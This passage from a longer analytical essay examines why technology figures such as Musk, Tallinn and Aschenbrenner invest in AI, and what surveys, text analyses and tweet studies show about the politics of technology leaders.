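Liability made the company more careful in other ways. Musk had spent weeks promoting data centres in space, but SpaceX told investors that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable, Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The filing was still incomplete. Four days after the shares began trading on 12 June, a shareholder group complained to the regulator that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI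 Omissions* (2026).

SpaceX's accounts show that its AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, the business took $7.7 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending. SpaceX values its possible markets at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI.

Its largest disclosed AI customer is Anthropic, a competitor, which agreed in May 2026 to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, more than four times what the AI business earned in 2025. Someone determined to beat Anthropic to AGI, or someone who feared AGI, would hesitate to supply it, but a company that wanted to rent out spare computing capacity would not.

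SpaceX warned investors that a slowdown in AI would reduce the need for its orbital data centres. Musk therefore spoke against his company's disclosed interest when he gave some support to a slower pace that September, although his support was not binding. xAI's approach to safety is harder to reconcile with his warnings. According to the advocacy group Encode, former OpenAI employees sent SpaceX's investors a letter citing a *Washington Post* report that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January 2026. Musk would presumably have hired more if he had entered the race to be more careful than his competitors.

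### Tallinn's Plan A

Tallinn was sceptical about AI risk until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. He later became an early backer and director of DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* reports that by 2023 he had invested in nearly 180 start-ups, including about half a dozen AI laboratories.

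In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that if someone was going to fund these companies anyway, it was better for the money to come from a worried investor, who could then argue for caution from the inside. When Amodei left OpenAI, Tallinn contacted him immediately and later led a $124 million round for his new company. He declined a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted. He also saw the drawback from the start, and called the creation of another laboratory "proliferation".

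Displacement works only when other money is available. Suppose a start-up wants $100 million and other investors offer $80 million. If Tallinn puts in $30 million, the others supply the remaining $70 million. He has displaced $10 million of their money and added $20 million to the total, so two-thirds of his investment speeds up the work he fears. If the others had offered the full $100 million, he would have added nothing. The strategy is therefore safest in popular companies that hardly need him, where he also has the least influence. The investors he displaces may also fund a less careful rival.

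Tallinn concluded in April 2023 that "Plan A failed." Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign the pause letter, which his own institute had organised. He complained that they were worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but added, "I'm not sure if anyone should be" building such systems. DeepMind had not given him lasting influence either, because Google bought the whole company.

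By then Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A cap would hurt companies whose value depends on training larger models, and he had a stake in one of them, Anthropic. His support is therefore a costly signal, unlike Musk's signature. Tallinn had also publicly doubted whether Anthropic should be doing this work at all, which makes it less likely that he supported a cap to protect the company from newcomers.

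### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays totaling about 165 pages.

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on counting factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used to train the best models grows by about half a factor of ten a year, or 3.2 times, and that better algorithms add roughly the same gain. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about ten each year and 10,000 over four years. He adds what he calls "unhobbling", the gains from giving a model tools and time to think. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. Another jump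 of that size by 2027 might produce a system that can do an AI researcher's job.

A laboratory could then run millions of copies of that researcher. Aschenbrenner thinks they might fit ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less, taking AI from human level to far beyond it. He also expects the largest computing cluster of 2030 to cost more than a trillion dollars and use over a fifth of America's electricity. The weakest step in his argument is the extrapolation from school ages to research, since a model that passes exams may still lack something researchers need. But in September 2026 Amodei described AI as already helping to build its successors, about when Aschenbrenner had expected.

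Aschenbrenner thinks that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, though he expects the problem to be solvable. He also thinks the laboratories guard their secrets so badly that they are handing them to China. He predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI in something like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028, and he wants it to. In his view, a two-year lead over China would let America spend some of that time on safety, while a two-month lead would force it to rush. His plan relies on a careful state taking the lead, as others rely on a careful company, and it has the same weakness, because a crash programme in America gives China a reason to start its own.

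Aschenbrenner rejects both the doomers and the effective accelerationists. He credits the doomers with recognizing early that AGI was coming, but calls their thinking "ossified" and their proposals for an indefinite pause unworkable, and says they ignore the danger from dictatorships. He agrees with the effective accelerationists that progress must continue, but calls them "dilettantes" who want to build small products on top of other people's models. In his view, they deny the risks by denying AGI itself, which makes them the real "stagnationists". This criticism fits many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles, but not Verdon, who expects machine life to spread among the stars.

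His earlier working paper "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020) comes closer to accelerationism. He argued that faster economic growth may make humanity safer in the long run, because richer societies spend more on safety and so get through the dangerous period sooner. If this period lasts 50 years with a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. If faster growth halves the period to 25 years but raises the annual risk to 1.5 per cent, the chance rises to about 69 per cent. If the annual risk more than doubles, however, the chance falls. An intelligence explosion that moves too fast for anyone to respond might well raise the risk that much, so someone could accept the paper's argument and still want the explosion to go slowly.

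### The fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, in 2024. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year, when the S&P 500 gained about 6 per cent. Six months of gains during a boom in AI shares are weak evidence that his forecast is right. They show that other investors came to expect more spending on AI, which can happen whether or not AGI arrives.

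Large American investment managers must report their US-traded shares and some options to the regulator every quarter. The firm reported about $5.5 billion for the end of 2025. The holdings followed the essay's argument that electricity and data centres would run short. They included Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centres, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that was converting its sites for AI. The total overstates the money invested because managers report options at the value of the underlying shares. The reports also leave out short sales and investments in private companies, such as the fund's stake in Anthropic.

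Tallinn, Aschenbrenner's fund, Google and Amazon have all owned stakes in Anthropic. Tallinn wanted to restrain the company. Google and Amazon rent it computing power and hope to profit from its growth. Aschenbrenner's clients want a return, and he would have bought the shares for them whether he welcomed or feared the artificial general intelligence he considered plausible by 2027.

### Hedging against AI

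Fear of AI can be a reason to invest in it. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has studied "mission hedging", in which a charity invests in the industry it opposes so that it has most money when the industry does most harm. Suppose a donor has $100 million for AI safety. The money would stay at $100 million in bonds, while AI shares would turn it into $150 million if AI advances quickly or $40 million if it stalls. If both outcomes are equally likely, the shares are worth $95 million on average. But if each dollar does three times as much good when AI is advancing quickly, the bonds do 200 units of good on average (0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 100) and the shares do 245 (0.5 × 450 + 0.5 × 40). The donor should therefore buy the shares, despite their lower average return.

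| Belief behind the investment | Musk | Tallinn | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting speed | Fits his spending and the SpaceX filing, but not his support for SB 1047 | Fits the shares alone; his call for a cap rules it out | In part: wants America fast enough to afford caution |
| Expecting speed | Fits | Fits | Fits best |
| Seeking influence | Fits: he controls the company | Fits best, and is his own explanation | Fits the essay better than the fund |
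| Hedging | Hardly fits | Fits, since he also pays for research on AI risk | Possible for his own money, less so for his clients' |

Musk is hardly hedging, because a hedge, like fire insurance, is supposed to leave the danger unchanged, and he builds the systems he warned about. By the same test, Aschenbrenner's investments are closer to a hedge than Tallinn's. When Aschenbrenner's fund buys CoreWeave shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them, which hardly speeds up AI. When Tallinn led Anthropic's funding round, the money went to Anthropic, which spent it on building AI. Although Tallinn called for a pause, his investments probably did more to speed up AI than Aschenbrenner's.

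## Studies of technology leaders as a group

The example of the 100 founders used an arbitrary figure of 20 accelerationists. Research on technology leaders as a group might provide a better estimate. Scholars have read the leaders' essays, asked founders about their politics and counted the words in billionaires' tweets. But they studied related beliefs, such as faith in technology and dislike of regulation, rather than accelerationism itself.

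### Fourteen essays

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) tries to measure how much AI industry leaders trust technology to solve social problems. The doctrine has four parts: treating social questions as technical ones, looking for a single fix, ranking technology above other remedies, and having an almost religious faith in its power. Each part strengthens the next. Someone who sees bad schools as a technical problem will look for a technical fix, such as an AI tutor, and prefer it to hiring teachers. If the tutor seems to work, that person will approach the next problem with more faith in technology. Pérez-Urbina describes effective accelerationism as a version of the doctrine that makes speeding up technological progress a moral duty, so a person can hold the doctrine without being an accelerationist.

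The study starts from 19 people, who are the heads and technology chiefs of Nvidia and the five largest companies in generative AI, the managing partners of four venture firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. In March 2025 Pérez-Urbina found 32 blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words that members of the group had published since 2017. Pérez-Urbina kept the seven people who had written most and most often, and chose two texts by each. The seven are Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. This method favours people who often write essays. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, and Huang and Zuckerberg are also missing from the final list.

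Pérez-Urbina labelled the 14 texts sentence by sentence. Sentences that promise a near-perfect future or call technology the engine of progress are labelled as for the doctrine, and sentences that contradict such beliefs as against it. Replies to worries about AI also receive labels. Each label is worth 1 or 2 points, counted per 1,000 words so that texts of different lengths can be compared. Adherence is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it. Balance is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, and ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

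In the paper's example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, with a weight of 2, and four that put efficiency first, with a weight of 1. At three and two sentences per 1,000 words, these score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Replies to critics that reinforce the doctrine add 2 points, for a total of 10, and the points against the doctrine total 5. Adherence is therefore 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5/15, or 0.33.

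The texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine on average but varied widely. Andreessen's two 2023 essays and Altman's "The Intelligence Age" were strongly in favour and one-sided. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, were at the opposite end. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-perfect future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination justifies enormous investment and makes critics look like enemies of progress.

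In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admits that AI carries some risk, then manages, justifies or resolves that risk in a way that favours technology. In the fourteenth, his manifesto, Andreessen admits no risk at all. Pérez-Urbina calls the habit insidious because it makes a technical fix seem the natural answer to any harm. But all seven authors do it, including Amodei in the speech that scored lowest, so it does not distinguish an accelerationist from a worried engineer.

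Some scoring rules cause a similar problem. An author who personally acknowledges a risk gets a point against the doctrine, but one who mentions other people's concerns gets a point for it. Proposing a technical safeguard counts as much for the doctrine as dismissing the danger outright. A researcher who had spent years trying to detect deception in AI models could therefore get a score similar to Andreessen's.

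Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai went from mild scepticism in a 2020 article on why AI needs regulation to strong enthusiasm in a 2025 post about a summit in Paris. Altman went from moderate to extreme between July and September 2024. Pérez-Urbina warns that such changes may reflect the audience and the occasion. That seems likely for Altman, since two months is a short time for his views to change that much, and for Amodei, who addressed a safety summit in 2023 and set out to describe AI's benefits in 2024.

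Pérez-Urbina draws a less cautious conclusion from the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. Eighteen of the 19 did not sign it, and the paper treats this as a sign that they disagreed with the dominant concern for safety. Musk, the one who signed, had just set up his own AI company, and Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions.

Pérez-Urbina wrote the paper alone and reports no second coder. Researchers who label texts often have two people work separately and then publish how often they agree, because readers differ over whether a statement is a forecast or an article of faith. In the worked example, a second reader who took three of the six sentences about progress as plain history would lower the adherence score from 5 to 2. Pérez-Urbina publishes the full list of labels and weights, so others can repeat the exercise, and says the scores are a guide to closer reading, not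 an objective measure of anyone's beliefs.

Of the 19 people on the list, only Andreessen has professed accelerationism in a manifesto, which gives a rough rate of 5 per cent. In the example of the 100 founders, campaigning against a licence that would have hurt smaller rivals raised the probability of accelerationism from 0.2 to 0.6. With a starting probability of one in 19, the same campaign raises it only to 0.25. The count misses anyone who holds the doctrine quietly, and it includes Andreessen even though his manifesto keeps people in charge of the machine. Still, a critic who sees an accelerationist behind every fight over regulation has probably started from too high a probability.

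### What founders want from government

Surveys reach technology leaders who publish nothing. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra approached 4,245 founders and chief executives listed on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) responded, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most of the 603 were millionaires. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week.

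Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had supported Trump. Eighty-two per cent wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes, and 76 per cent wanted to raise taxes on people earning more than $250,000 a year. But 82 per cent also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted trade unions to lose influence. The researchers then asked all respondents to choose between regulating business tightly, taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes, both, or neither.

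| Preferred policy | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate without redistributing | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The column for millionaires is based on only about 70 people, but the founders also differ sharply from both groups of donors. They are not libertarians either, since 23.5 per cent agreed that they would like a government that provides only national defence and police, compared with 44 per cent of ordinary Democrats and 63 per cent of ordinary Republicans.

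Founders might dislike regulation because it costs them money, so the researchers looked for cases in which founders had nothing to gain. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. Of the founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most of the public, Democrats and Republicans alike, thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

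Another comparison covered three technology industries and three others, including oil and health insurance. On a scale from 0 to 1, founders' opposition to regulating the non-technology industries was 0.08 higher than Democrats'. For the technology industries, the gap was 0.01 wider, which could be due to chance.

Stanford computer science students, who did not yet have companies to protect, gave similar answers. Fifty-seven per cent chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 per cent of biology students. Broockman and colleagues concede that the students may have been thinking of their future careers. Career interest would not explain why students who expected to become rich wanted to tax the rich, or why they sided with the florists.

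Software founders earn nothing from the price of roses, so their answers to the florist question show that their hostility to regulation is partly sincere. Most arguments about technology leaders lack a test of this kind. But the conviction behind the hostility is an ordinary liking for markets, which falls well short of accelerationist doctrine.

By these results, Altman is a more typical founder than Andreessen, since he proposed a dividend funded by company taxes and later came to dislike prior approval. Andreessen is closer to the one in five founders who wanted neither regulation nor redistribution.

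The survey underrepresents companies that had shut down, because their founders were harder to reach. Its respondents were successful founders, but most were far less wealthy than Musk or Zuckerberg. The questions covered drones, self-driving cars and internet data but not advanced AI, and someone who considers taxi regulations absurd could still support licensing superintelligence.

### Fifty thousand tweets

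For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey took the 100 richest people in technology from a *Forbes* list of August 2017 and asked them for interviews. Only one agreed, so the researchers instead collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American users.

The researchers counted words and ignored grammar and context. Words connected with merit appeared in 4,633 of the elite's tweets and 2,267 of the other users'. Words for achievement were also about twice as common. The elite wrote about the future more often and more cheerfully. The researchers also read the websites of 60 of the elite's charitable foundations and the letters that 17 of the 100 wrote when they joined the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. The letters used religious words half as often as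 those of other wealthy donors. Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words on the foundations' sites, although the foundations mainly supported education and research.

Counting words identifies the subjects of tweets better than the opinions in them. The researchers' list of words for merit includes "great", "value" and "plus", which companies also use to advertise products. Their list for democracy includes "popular", "conference" and "convention", so a tweet inviting programmers to a conference counts as one about democracy. The elite used the democracy words in 2.7 per cent of their tweets and the public in 1.4 per cent, but some of that difference may come from tweets about conferences.

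Brockmann and colleagues also conclude that the elite deny any link between money and democracy. In the elite's tweets, words for power correlated with words for money (0.21) and with words for democracy (0.11), but words for money and democracy were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers call this logically inconsistent, but two positive correlations do not require the third to be positive. If two of the correlations are a and b, the third can lie anywhere within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab. For 0.21 and 0.11, that range runs from about −0.95 to 0.99. In ordinary users' tweets, the correlation between money and democracy was 0.05, not much higher than in the elite's.

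Finally, Brockmann and colleagues trained a program to tell the two groups' tweets apart, and it was right 84 per cent of the time. They infer that the technology elite is probably a "class for itself", Marx's term for a class that knows its own interests. However, all the themes they measured, including merit, power and democracy, together explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between the groups. The program may have relied mainly on rich technology founders' mentions of Tesla, Airbnb and one another. The researchers acknowledge that publicists may have written some of the tweets, though they doubt that publicists would misrepresent their clients.

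The industry's employees are less distinctive than its leaders. In *The high-tech elite?*, Be’ery and Epstein (2025) used European surveys from 2012 to 2020 and found that technology workers valued openness to change and individualism but were neither a completely separate group nor a uniform one.

### Since the AI boom

The survey and most of the tweets come from before 2020, when wealthy people in technology still favoured the Democrats. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) reports that billionaires who had made their money in technology or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020. In 2024 they gave about $509 million more to Republicans. If that figure includes the $294 million Musk spent that year, as it appears to, the Republican margin without him was about $215 million. The newspaper counted technology and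 finance together, so the figures do not show how much giving by technology billionaires alone had changed.

Neil Malhotra, who co-wrote the 2017 survey, told The Hill in 2024 that some prominent founders and investors had taken "a right-wing turn since around 2020". His remark covered only prominent figures. Almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters did not vote for Trump that year, according to Fortune (2025). The group VCs for Kamala collected the signatures of 830 venture capitalists whose firms managed $300 billion, more than three times what Andreessen Horowitz manages. The signatories were self-selected, so the list does not show how most investors voted, but it does show that Andreessen did not speak for all of them. According to The New York Review of Books in 2024, Trumpism was still a minority tendency among the technology elite.

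If founders already disliked regulation and the Biden administration regulated more, some could have moved their donations from Democrats to Republicans without changing their opinions. An article in *American Affairs* uses the 2017 survey to dispute the idea of a "rightward shift", pointing out that there was always tension between the industry and the Democrats. *The Washington Post* gives a similar explanation, that technology billionaires rebelled against the administration's criticism and policing of their industry.

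The backers of the super PAC network Leading the Future fit this explanation. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) names the investors Ron Conway, a longtime Democratic donor, and Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter. The backers agree about regulation despite their disagreements about presidents. Fortune (2026) reported in May that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to postpone an executive order on AI.

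The 2017 survey gave reason to expect that pressure, but not that the leaders of several AI companies would give some support to slower development in September 2026. Nobody in 2017 had asked founders what they would do if they came to fear their own products. The donations also do not show whether founders still want higher taxes on the rich, because a gift to a party supports its whole programme. Finding out would require asking them the 2017 questions again.

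### The Californian Ideology and the Culture

Critics described the politics of Silicon Valley long before anyone called it accelerationist. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's essay "The Californian Ideology" (1996) described the early internet industry's outlook as a blend of the counterculture and the free market. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, say this ideology combined faith in reason and progress, bohemian manners, the belief that technology determines how society develops, and a right-wing libertarian attachment to property. They argue that it later divided into an egalitarian wing and a neoreactionary one, and that today's technology billionaires express their industry's ideology and did not invent it.

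Boucher and McAvan study technology billionaires' taste for the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, a socialist who disliked the very rich. His Culture novels depict a society without money or compulsory work, run by superintelligent machines called Minds for the benefit of humans and other beings. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind, and his family office is named after the novel *Excession*. Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Hassabis has called the series the best picture of a future after AGI, and Amodei discusses it in "Machines of Loving Grace".

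Boucher and McAvan think Iain M. Banks's Culture novels give the billionaires who read them a way to justify harm. In the books, a secret service called Special Circumstances does wicked things for good ends. A reader who expects a similar utopia may excuse unemployment or authoritarian government today as necessary to reach it. Boucher and McAvan think the novels also make it seem natural for machines to govern without politics. They do not claim that fiction determines what the billionaires do.

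The Culture, the society in Banks's novels, would count as a break with the present order, but it does not treat humans as dispensable. They live long, pampered lives but are no longer in charge, which places the Culture between Land's future and Andreessen's. This may be why readers who disagree about AI can all admire it. Zuckerberg and Hassabis had both recommended Banks, yet in September 2026 they gave opposite answers about whether the industry needed to slow down together, so a taste for the novels does not predict a person's views on speed. Boucher and McAvan's introduction connects Altman to the books only through other people's comparisons between them and OpenAI's plans.

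The three descriptions can be set against the studies' main findings.

| Finding | Accelerationism | The Californian Ideology | Boucher and McAvan's techno-libertarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders dislike regulation | Predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Founders support higher taxes and universal health care | Only the left-wing version predicts it | Does not | Does not |
| Founders are liberal on social questions | Has little to say | Predicts it | Has difficulty with it |
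| Essays join utopia to inevitable progress | In part: Land promises no utopia | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| The richest donors move to the Republicans | In part, if Republicans offer fewer rules | In part, for the same reason | Predicts it |
| Leaders disagree about AI's dangers | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The Californian Ideology fits the evidence best. Its bohemian half matches the finding that 96 per cent of surveyed founders supported same-sex marriage, and its market half matches their views on firing workers. Barbrook and Cameron also wrote two decades before the survey, whereas Boucher and McAvan already knew that the billionaires had moved to the right when they described the movement. Accelerationism fits less well because the studies found little that is distinctive to it. Founders wanted fewer rules, but they also wanted to keep the present order and improve health care.

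Both descriptions of technology leaders as libertarian are wrong about taxes. Boucher and McAvan, however, are writing about a handful of billionaires in the 2020s, not hundreds of founders in 2017, and the donations suggest that the two groups' politics have diverged.

None of the three explains why the seven essayists disagree most about danger. Barbrook and Cameron's optimists worried about governments and monopolies, and in 1996 had no reason to worry that their software might escape their control. Amodei and Andreessen share much of the optimists' hope for technology but draw opposite conclusions about slowing it down.
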